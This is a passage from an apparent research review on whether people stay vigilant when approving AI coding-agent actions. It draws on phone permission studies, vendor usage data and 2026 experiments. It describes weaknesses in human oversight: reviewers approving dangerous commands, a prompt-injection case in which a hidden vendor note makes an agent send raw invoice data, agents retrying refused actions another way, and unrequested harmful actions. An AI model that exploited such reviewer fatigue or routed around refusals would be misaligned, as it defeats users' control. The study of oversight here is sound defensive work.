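The apps and their users changed too. In November 2016, only 24% of Android users had version 6.0 or later, and Elbitar and colleagues report that new apps and updates did not have to use the new system until about three years after its release. Developers had time to drop requests that people were likely to refuse, and users got used to the prompts. Participants in the study by Bonné and colleagues refused about half as many requests as people in the 2015 study had wanted to block, and the researchers suggest that users may be getting more comfortable. They rightly treat this as a hypothesis, because their study recorded real answers at first use, while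 the 2015 study asked about hypothetical refusals of many later uses.

Of these studies, only the mockup experiment changed the timing and nothing else. It found that people approve requests more often when they see them in context and, if they get no explanation, feel better about their decision. None of the studies of runtime prompts included requests that the researchers knew to be harmful, so they don't provide a catch rate. The three-week experiment with forbidden permissions included such requests, but it used lists shown before installation.

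The new system may not have interrupted people much more often than the old one. Participants in the 2017 study each installed about 20 apps in six weeks. They would have seen about 18 permission lists under the old system, and they made about 17 permission decisions under the new one, or less than one every two days. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the rate was about two every three days. People therefore gave their fairly thoughtful answers to runtime prompts when they had very few to answer.

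## What these findings predict for people approving agent actions

The phone users who gave sensible reasons for their answers faced less than one permission decision a day. A programmer who approves each step of a small code fix may answer five prompts in a few minutes, as many as those phone users saw in a week or two. If the evidence from phones and browsers applies to agents despite this difference, it supports seven falsifiable predictions.

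### Seven predictions

1. Catch rates fall as prompts accumulate. Students in the app-store experiment whose prompts always looked the same caught 87% of forbidden permissions at the start and 55% after about 70 prompts. The prediction fails if reviewers who have just answered 70 harmless prompts catch as many planted dangerous requests as reviewers who have answered five. A rising grant rate wouldn't confirm it, because users may also approve more once they learn, correctly, that an agent is reliable.

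2. Catch rates are low when dangerous requests are rare. In visual search, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers answer the same number of prompts and catch the same share of dangerous requests at both base rates, the prediction is wrong.

3. Harmless prompts dull the response to dangerous ones that look like them. After dismissing 14 score notifications, people accepted a similar-looking location request nearly twice as often. In three further experiments, published in December 2025, Vance and colleagues found that a warning suffers less from this effect if it looks different from routine notifications or if people have to answer it in a different way. For agents, the test is to show the same dangerous request after a run of routine prompts, either in the usual dialog or in a distinctive one. Equal catch rates would count against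 the prediction.

4. Users escape frequent prompts through blanket permissions. This follows from the cost of attention more than from anything researchers observed on phones, where one "allow" usually covered all later uses and left people with little to escape. It fails if people who get many prompts are no more likely to choose "always allow", or to switch prompts off, than people who get few. Researchers would have to assign the number of prompts at random, since people who trust an agent may both use it more and give it broader permissions.

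5. People judge a request better when it states the consequences in context than when it shows only a raw command. Most Android users misunderstood the permissions in the old list, and commands can be harder still. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Judging better has to mean catching more dangerous requests without refusing more harmless ones. If stating the consequences only makes people refuse more of everything, the prediction fails.

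6. People give more scrutiny to a few decisions about substance than to many about single steps. Whether to email every customer is a decision about substance, while whether to run the command that opens the address book is a decision about a step. Chrome's redesigned certificate warning kept its effect for months among people who rarely saw it, which supports the part about rarity. The part about substance has less behind it. Reviewers who make one such decision should spend longer on it, and catch a planted problem more often, than reviewers who approve 30 steps toward the same outcome. If they don't, the prediction is wrong.

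7. Changing a prompt's appearance helps, but not for long enough. In the app-store experiment, students with changing prompts still had a catch rate of 76% at the end. If their decline had continued at the same pace, they would have reached 55% after roughly twice as many prompts as the other group. Two opposite results would refute this: a changing appearance could make no difference, or it could keep catch rates steady through months of ordinary use.

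The prediction about rarity is the hardest to test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in catch rate from 93% to 70%, as in visual search, researchers need roughly 41 dangerous requests at each base rate, treating every answer as independent. If half of all requests are dangerous, that takes 82 prompts. If only 1% are, it takes 4,100 prompts, or 82 people answering 50 each. If fewer people answered more prompts each, researchers couldn't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of accumulation. Experiments with a higher base rate are much easier to run, but if rarity does lower catch rates, they will overestimate how often reviewers catch dangerous requests when those requests are rare.

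### How agent approvals differ from app permissions

| | Phone app | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who answers | The general public | Often an experienced programmer |
| How often | Less than once a day in the studies of runtime prompts | Possibly dozens of times in one task |
| What changes between requests | The app and the kind of data | The command or edit, inside the same dialog |
| Who chose the action | The app's developer, in advance | The model, while working on the user's task |
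| What happens after a refusal | The app does without the data | The agent may try another way |
| What can cause harm | Usually one kind of access | One action, or several harmless ones together |
| Whether the user can undo it | Seldom, once the app has sent the data elsewhere | Often for edits to code, seldom for sent messages |

Reviewers should become less careful sooner when a single task produces many prompts. When Vance and colleagues showed people a score notification after every picture, their responses sped up steeply over about the first four notifications and then leveled off. Those notifications were harmless, so answering them quickly did no damage, but a reviewer who settled into a routine that fast would do so before the agent finished its first task.

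Prompts that arrive while someone is busy may get even less attention. BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* describes a study in which 74% of people ignored a security message that appeared as they were closing a web page, 79% ignored one during a video, and 87% ignored one while transferring a confirmation code. The researchers recommended delaying such messages until people are free. That is harder with an agent, which stops working until someone answers. A programmer who has turned to another job has a good reason to get rid of the prompt quickly.

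Expertise should raise catch rates, because a programmer can recognize a destructive command that most phone users wouldn't understand. But experts will probably still miss a larger share of harmful actions when those actions are rare, as trained radiologists and airport screeners do with rare targets. Their catch rate may start higher and still fall by a similar proportion.

The effect of rarity on reviewers may depend on the feedback they get about their mistakes. Caruso and colleagues describe a road-hazard task in which people missed more of the rare hazards only when they received feedback. In a task identifying abnormal blood cells, feedback made both experts and novices more reluctant to report a rare target, and without it neither group changed reliably. People who approve agent actions get lopsided feedback. If they refuse something harmless, the work visibly stalls, but if they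 approve a data leak, they may never find out. They would therefore learn to approve more, whatever their expertise.

The approval dialog stays the same, but each command in it is new. That variety may keep people interested, but it also makes a quick answer less reliable. Someone who has already decided whether a map app may use their location can answer that request correctly at a glance, but they can't learn much from a glance at an unfamiliar command. In the app-store experiment, students' catch rate fell even though the listed permissions changed from app to app. The students saw only a short set of permissions, though, so real commands might hold attention better.

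An agent chooses its own actions, so it may respond to a refusal by trying another way to reach the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, distinguishes forbidding an agent to read a password file from forbidding anything that requires the password. Current prompts mostly offer the narrower refusal. If an agent tries three routes to the same harmful result, and the reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each one independently, the chance of stopping all three is only 51%. A reviewer who has just refused one attempt would probably be more suspicious of the next, so the real chance should be higher. The agent's persistence can also help the user, because refusing an action is less disruptive if the agent can finish the task another way. Android users seem to have refused more once a refusal no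 longer meant giving up the whole app.

Approving actions one at a time works less well when harm builds up over several steps, even if the reviewer is attentive. An agent might read a customer list, copy part of it into a report and then publish the report. The user may have good reason to allow each step and still not want the outcome. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with an approval screen that links a request to what the agent has already done and shows the combined consequence. App permissions can also cause harm in combination, but an agent's user has to follow a sequence that the model generates as it runs.

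Version control, which keeps earlier copies of code, reduces the damage from a careless approval. It also makes careless approval more reasonable, since checking an edit for a minute makes little sense if undoing it takes ten seconds. Missing many reversible mistakes is therefore poor evidence of fatigue. The danger is that people get used to approving quickly and do the same for actions they can't undo, such as sending a message or deleting files that have no copy. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts state whether and how the user can reverse an action, which would help people tell reversible actions from irreversible ones.

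### Whether the analogy holds

The best argument against all these predictions is that the user of an agent knows what the task is for. Someone who has asked an agent to fix a failing test knows at once that it shouldn't be opening their email. By contrast, people who see a certificate error were only trying to visit a website, and they usually can't tell a real attack from a badly configured server.

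Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that people are the only reliable authority on their own intentions. For example, whether an agent may safely delete all the temporary files in a project depends on how the user uses those files. If the instructions leave this out, even a perfect model can't infer it from them. On this view, approval prompts concern something people know better than anyone, unlike certificate warnings, which concern something they hardly understand.

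Some browser evidence also counts against putting too much weight on habituation. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. People gave many different reasons for heeding or ignoring the warnings, and these varied with the situation. No single problem, such as habituation, explained most of the bad decisions. If habituation doesn't explain most bad decisions about browser warnings, it may matter even less to people who understand the task in front of them.

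This argument is right about requests that plainly don't belong to the task. But people can know the purpose of a task without knowing which steps it requires, and they use agents partly to avoid working those steps out. A user who wants a test to pass may have no idea whether `python3 setup.py` is necessary or what it will do. The most dangerous requests may also fit the task well, such as a request to install a malicious package whose name resembles that of a real one. Even on phones, where people could see what an app was for, they allowed 73% of the requests they hadn't expected.

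People can also fail to use knowledge they have. The students in the app-store experiment had passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse, yet by the end, those who saw the unchanging prompt missed nearly half of those permissions. Vance and colleagues argue that because habituation is unconscious, it can spread from routine notifications to warnings even when a person could consciously tell the two apart.

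People can't easily report a lapse of attention they didn't notice, which limits what Malkin and Egelman's survey can show. Browser warnings are also rare, so habituation had little chance to become the main problem.

Software permission prompts are therefore a better guide to whether people will keep reading an agent's requests than to how well they will judge the ones they read. People who read a request should often judge it better than they would a certificate error, because they know the task, but that knowledge doesn't obviously keep them from ceasing to read. An experiment could test this by planting dangerous requests, some clearly unrelated to the task and some that seem to fit it, both early and late in a long session. Knowing the task protects reviewers in a way that phone and browser users' knowledge did not if they still catch nearly all the unrelated requests after dozens of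 harmless prompts, but not if they catch far fewer of both kinds.

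## Usage data from coding agents

Companies that make coding agents can log how people answer real prompts, much as Google and Mozilla do for their browsers. Anthropic has published most of the available figures, and OpenAI a few. Both companies released many of these numbers while introducing software that replaces prompt-by-prompt approval, so they had a reason to show that the old system worked badly. Most of the figures also predate August 14, 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans.

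### How often an agent needs approval

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720, about one in 14, required access outside it. Such requests are often routine, such as a network call or a short Python script. With manual approval, each of the 720 would have stopped the agent until the user answered.

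OpenAI had a second agent judge those requests instead. It approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex continued in a safer way. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, so users were interrupted 3 times instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and note that the ratios depend on the kind of work and the sandbox setup.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and each led to about ten actions on average. At OpenAI's rate of one in 14, about three of those 40 actions would need approval. A user who ran ten such sessions in a day would answer about 30 prompts, while the phone users in the studies of runtime permissions answered less than one a day. This estimate combines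 data from two companies' products, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful. Without a sandbox, the number of prompts would be higher.

### The approval rate

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was 97%, which means the refusal rate had fallen by more than half. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests "many users are clicking through reflexively".

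Approval fatigue could explain the rise, but so could better models, which propose fewer actions that users don't want. The mix of people answering prompts may also have changed, since users who switched to auto mode after its release in March then answered few prompts. Saved rules should have lowered the rate, because they remove requests that users always approve. Anthropic doesn't say what period either figure covers or whether it counted prompts the same way both times.

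In May, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* claimed more directly that users pay less attention to each approval the more approvals they see. It added that approval fatigue had appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. This fits the first of the seven predictions. However, Anthropic gave no measurements of how attention changed, such as response times early and late in a session, so the claim is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

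The approval rate can't fill that gap, because even a large difference in vigilance barely changes it when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and reviewers approve every harmless one. A perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all requests. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers did in an experiment, approves 99.93%, which is less than half a percentage point higher.

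Real users refuse far more often than either of these reviewers. At an approval rate of 97%, they refuse 30 requests in 1,000, and if only 5 of the 1,000 are dangerous, at least 25 of the refused requests are harmless. A user may reasonably refuse a harmless request because the agent is about to edit the wrong file or because the user prefers another method. Such disagreements about the work therefore probably affect the approval rate much more than danger does. If they became less common, the approval rate could rise from 93% to 97% while the catch rate stayed the same or improved. By the formula given earlier, an approval rate of 97% rules out a perfect catch rate only if more than 3% of requests are dangerous.

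OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved about 99% of requests in ordinary use, but in tests it refused about 90% of synthetic cases of overreach.

### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans. This fits the prediction that people scrutinize decisions about substance more than single steps. Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, in which a model attributed each decision in the transcripts to the user or to Claude, is also consistent with it. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change or which commands to run.

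But the gap between 39% and 3% does not measure scrutiny. A plan is a draft, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a better one. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed changes, a user who reviewed both with perfect care would reject them at these same rates. To compare scrutiny, we would need to know how many bad plans and bad commands users approved.

Users may also defer to the agent on decisions they do think about. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, the analysts chose the option that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favor.

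Still, the 39% is evidence that coding agent users don't accept every dialog regardless of what it asks, much as the gap between camera and notification requests was for Chrome users.

### Rules and settings that avoid prompts

Approval rates cover only the prompts that appear, and many users have arranged to see fewer of them. Anthropic published these figures for Claude Code in August:

| What users did | Share | Share of what |
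| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users in June 2026 |
| Used bypass mode, or chose "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users |
| Started with prompts off, in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

Many of the rules for shell commands, the typed commands that run programs, are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts with the name of an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic treats these as nearly equivalent, since a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can. It is unclear from the wording whether the percentages refer to all active users or only to those who wrote a rule. If they refer to all active users, about 48% had given the agent nearly free use of the shell, including nearly everyone who had written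 a rule. If they refer only to rule writers, the share is about 24% of all active users.

OpenAI found the same behavior among its own staff, who presumably understand the risks better than most people. Trębacz and colleagues report that "a sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex session without a sandbox or approvals. Trębacz and colleagues also report that frustrated users switch to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox blocks nothing.

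The 62% is less alarming than it looks because it combines two very different choices. Clicking "don't ask again" for `npm test *` removes some harmless prompts and may help the user read the remaining ones more carefully, while using bypass mode gives up review altogether. The figure also seems to include anyone who has done either even once.

The 25% is more worrying, although the danger depends on where the agent runs. Anthropic provides a container, an enclosed environment, for running Claude Code unattended. A session with prompts off is much less risky inside such a container than on a laptop that holds the company's passwords, and the published figure doesn't separate the two.

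These numbers fit the prediction that users grant blanket permissions to escape frequent prompts. Anthropic says that many users set up broad rules for convenience, and that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing checks entirely. But the figures don't establish that frequent prompts are the cause, because they don't compare people who get many prompts with similar people who get few. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, but a saved rule stays until someone deletes it, so the share can rise simply because people have had longer to write one.

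### From approving to monitoring

Some people who stop approving each action may still watch what the agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced Claude Code users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes the main results. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work that follows one instruction from the user.

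The increase in automatic approval could mean that users are becoming less careful. Disasters are rare and attention takes effort, so after hundreds of sessions without a disaster, people may stop expecting one and pay less attention. Anthropic instead interprets the results as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The increase in interruptions is the best evidence for this interpretation, since people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less often.

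The interruption rate can't show whether monitoring catches as many dangerous actions as approval did, because most interruptions seem to be about getting the work done. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but none of these categories is about stopping a dangerous action.

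The two groups may also have differed from the start. The study covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may always have been more willing to let an agent run. Anthropic also suggests that part of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to suit themselves, since Claude Code asked for approval by default. Following the same people over time would show how much each of them changed. Anthropic's follow-up in June, an analysis of 400,000 sessions, measured who made the decisions but gave no new figures for automatic approval.

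Careful monitoring also takes a lot of work. In the June analysis, Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which takes about ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Claude typically wrote 3,200 words per turn for users who appeared to be experts on the task, compared with about 600 for novices, so the people best able to spot a mistake had the most to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of their agents, which suggests that reading everything isn't practical.

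An interruption can also come too late. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so someone who looks away for a minute will often find the work finished. That matters most for actions the user can't undo. Anthropic acknowledged in May that monitoring is fallible because users must be skilled and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course. It expects monitoring to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

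Oversight was also less common on complex work among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder, 87% of tool calls for simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight. For complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws, the share was 67%. Long tasks involve more steps, which makes approving each one less practical. The drop means people don't simply reserve their attention for the most demanding work, though a complex task isn't necessarily a dangerous one.

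### Serious harm with manual and automatic review

In its August announcement, Anthropic also compared how much harm occurred under each kind of review. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible, company-wide harm such as leaking all of a company's source code.

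Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found this gap at every severity level it tested.

This is more useful than an approval rate because it concerns harm rather than clicks. It also indicates that some serious mistakes happened even with a person in charge of approvals. But it has several weaknesses as a comparison of the two kinds of review.

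Users chose their own mode, possibly according to the risk. Anthropic had advised them since March not to treat auto mode as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have used manual approval for their most dangerous work, where a mistake is more likely to reach level 7. Other differences could favor manual approval. For example, auto mode lets Claude work for longer, which gives more chances for something to go wrong.

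The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contained serious unrequested harm. If the system flagged all 63 harmful sessions in each mode, but flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. The system could flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, it also flagged those in which auto mode had blocked something alarming. Anthropic didn't publish the number of flagged or total sessions in each mode, so readers can't check.

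Using a model as the grader may also bias the result in favor of auto mode, which itself relies on a model to block actions that look harmful. If the two models miss the same kinds of harm, the grader will tend to miss harm that auto mode allows more often than harm that a person approves. A check by human graders who didn't know which mode each session had used would help, but Anthropic doesn't report one.

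Some of the manual sessions may also have involved little manual review. Saved rules such as `python *` still apply in Manual mode, while auto mode ignores such broad rules and checks the commands. Because many users have broad rules, some of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions may never have appeared in a prompt. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how people use Manual mode than of how well they judge the requests they see.

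Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had changed the default, so it had an interest in a favorable result. Still, it acknowledged in March that automatic review is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully approves every action. The gap between 6.3% and 2.4% may be real for the average user but not apply to that person. Randomly assigning users to a mode, and counting harm in all sessions rather than only flagged ones, would give a much better estimate for both the average user and the careful one.

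## Experiments in which people approve or refuse agent actions

Three experiments from 2026 planted dangerous or unwanted requests among an AI agent's actions and measured how often people caught them. This catch rate can't be measured from usage data. Two more experiments from the same year tested whether a better display helps people find an agent's mistakes, and how often an agent should stop for a check.

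### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

The largest experiment appeared in Anthropic's August announcement about auto mode. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, in which they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured.

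Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic compared this with its auto mode classifier, which blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers approved. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. If people had reviewed everything the classifier let through and answered the same way, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

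Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment. A reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing all commands, so the two catch rates alone can't show how much better the classifier was at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. This matches the prediction about accumulating prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position. If the command appeared after a fixed amount of time, the testers who clicked fastest would have answered the most prompts by then, and they might have approved the command just as readily at the start. Anthropic also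 doesn't say how many testers were in each group, so readers can't tell how precise the two rates are.

The decline is similar in size to the one in the app-store experiment. When the prompt always looked the same in that experiment, the odds that a student would refuse a forbidden permission halved about every 26 prompts, which would divide the odds by 3.8 over 50 prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's figures divides them by 3.9. The match is partly luck, since Anthropic's figures are rounded and "50 or more" has no upper limit, but it makes it more plausible that repetition had a real effect.

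But repetition within the session explains very little of the low catch rate. If every tester had done as well as those who were shown the dangerous command early, the rate would have been 17% instead of 13.6%. Most testers approved the command even when it appeared near the start. Some may already have been habituated by using coding agents elsewhere, and a few prompts may be enough to settle into a routine. The study also gave testers little reason to refuse.

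The testers had no files of their own at risk. They didn't know the project, so they may have been unable to tell what a command would destroy. The students in the app-store experiment started with a much higher catch rate, but they knew what to refuse and believed they could lose course credit for mistakes. It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming, because the announcement calls them "professional testers" while the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers".

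Anthropic built the classifier and decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous, so its interest in a favorable result is a greater concern for the classifier's 89% than for the human participants' 13.6%. The human result is good evidence that paid people working on an unfamiliar, disposable project will approve almost anything. Programmers protecting their own databases would probably do better, but the experiment can't show by how much.

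### Everyday actions, approved one by one or by rule

People without technical training did much better with plainly described everyday actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the 18 actions it proposed were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking an airport ride. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the tasks called for, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

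Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, people allowed or denied every action. In the second, a language model had screened the actions in advance, letting eight necessary ones run and leaving ten for the user to decide, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

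| | Approval of every action | Automatic screening first | Users' own standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | About 40% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The screening should have helped under all four explanations of why people stop reading prompts. It removed only harmless requests, which nearly halved the number of prompts and raised the share of overreach among them from 39% to 70%. Yet people didn't catch more overreach. Their catch rate was six points lower with screening, which could easily be chance, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. People spent about 12 seconds on each prompt with screening and 8 without it, but that may only be because the model had removed easy decisions, such as whether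 to let the assistant search the inbox for trip confirmations.

Standing rules did poorly mostly because they included an option to be asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants each faced seven cases of overreach, 245 in all. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, or 67%. People who decided on every action approved 40% of the same kinds of overreach.

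Part of that gap is a selection effect. Someone who firmly objects to an assistant reading private messages can choose "never" and will then see no prompts about it, so the people who do see those prompts tend to be more permissive. But this can't explain most of the gap. Even if we count the 31 automatic blocks as refusals and the 15 automatic approvals as approvals, the group with rules let through 60% of all overreach, 20 percentage points more than the group asked to approve every action.

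It is not known why people approved so much after choosing "ask". Setting rules may have made them feel protected, so they looked less critically at what came through. Their earlier views don't fully explain the approvals. Before the simulated day, all participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle some similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant with an "ask" rule faced an overreaching action that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24 of those cases. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three arrangements, including the one that protected them least.

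The groups weren't entirely random, because Yan recruited extra people for the standing rules after the initial random assignment. Without those people, the rules' disadvantage compared with approving every action was slightly larger, at 25 percentage points, but only 16 people with rules remained. The disadvantage compared with automatic screening was less certain and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

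The catch rates depend on what counts as overreach. One of the seven cases was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. Of the 34 people who reviewed each action, 30 allowed the call. Excluding that case raises this group's catch rate from 60% to 68%. The early questions may have raised the catch rates, since several described an assistant doing things the user "didn't ask for". As with Anthropic's testers, no one's money or messages were at risk.

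Only 10 of the 140 rules were "allow", which doesn't support the prediction that people use blanket permissions to escape frequent prompts. But this was a weak test, because participants set their rules before they had seen any prompts from the assistant.

### What the prompt shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tests the prediction that people judge requests better when they see the consequences in context. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so someone who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

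The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each of them one of four displays. Each person made 12 decisions, half about unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
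| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last display of the invoice scenario, the reviewer reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is ready to send it to the auditor. The reviewer isn't told that this breaks the rules, and has to notice it by comparing the statement with the user's instruction, which appears above it.

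With this display, people refused 37 more of the 120 unsafe requests than with the short description, but only 7 more of the 120 harmless ones. They were therefore better at telling the two apart, and also somewhat more willing to refuse. Signal detection theory places requests on a scale of how suspicious they seem. If harmless requests average 0 on that scale, unsafe ones would average about 1.3 with the short description and 1.8 with the consequences stated.

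Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence, with the facts held constant, reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range was from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With only 20 people per display, the experiment couldn't show whether the statement works better than a log. The statement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

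The trade-off would change if dangerous requests were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous and people answer at the same rates as in the experiment. Compared with the short description, stating the consequences would lead people to refuse about 31 more dangerous requests, but also about 580 more harmless ones, and to spend 47 more hours reading. That may be worthwhile for payments or deletions, but hardly for every command. People also probably wouldn't keep spending half a minute reading each request when so few are dangerous. The researchers recommend that future studies vary how common violations are.

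A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the finished work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser to answer questions. Checking finished work differs from approving actions in advance, but it requires the same ability to spot a mistake in an agent's account of what it did.

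Their new display listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and listed the agent's assumptions. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one, which showed every step. Half the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the original, a difference of two answers out of 48.

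The published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgments with the new display both came from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the old one. When people missed a mistake, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. They found mistakes faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271.

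The check marks are a likely reason for the extra confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. Participants also tended to trust an answer because the agent's procedure seemed reasonable. With only 12 participants, both the increase in confidence and the lack of improvement in accuracy are uncertain. But participants missed almost half of the wrong answers even though they had nearly four minutes per answer and knew that their job was to look for mistakes, so inattention to repeated prompts can't be the whole problem.

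People can also miss defects when they oversee an agent that writes code. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used a coding agent to write functions. Some functions had a blatant defect, and others had a silent one that still passed the visible checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident even as they missed silent defects, because they had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault.

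### How often to stop for a check

If people can't review every step well, an agent could stop for review less often. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out when an agent should stop in order to finish a task correctly as quickly as possible. They first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. Most looked at the result, went back through the steps until they found the first error, explained how to fix it and waited while the agent redid the rest.

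Each check takes time, but a late check leaves more steps to search and redo. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is the sum of:

- the time to check the result at step *j*;
- the probability that all steps since *i* were correct, multiplied by the expected time to finish from *j*;
- for each step *m* where the first error could be, the probability that it is there, multiplied by the time to search up to *m*, explain the correction, redo steps *m* to *j*, and finish the task.

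An algorithm works backward from the end of the task, choosing the *j* with the lowest expected time for every possible *i*. It places checks closer together where the agent is less reliable.

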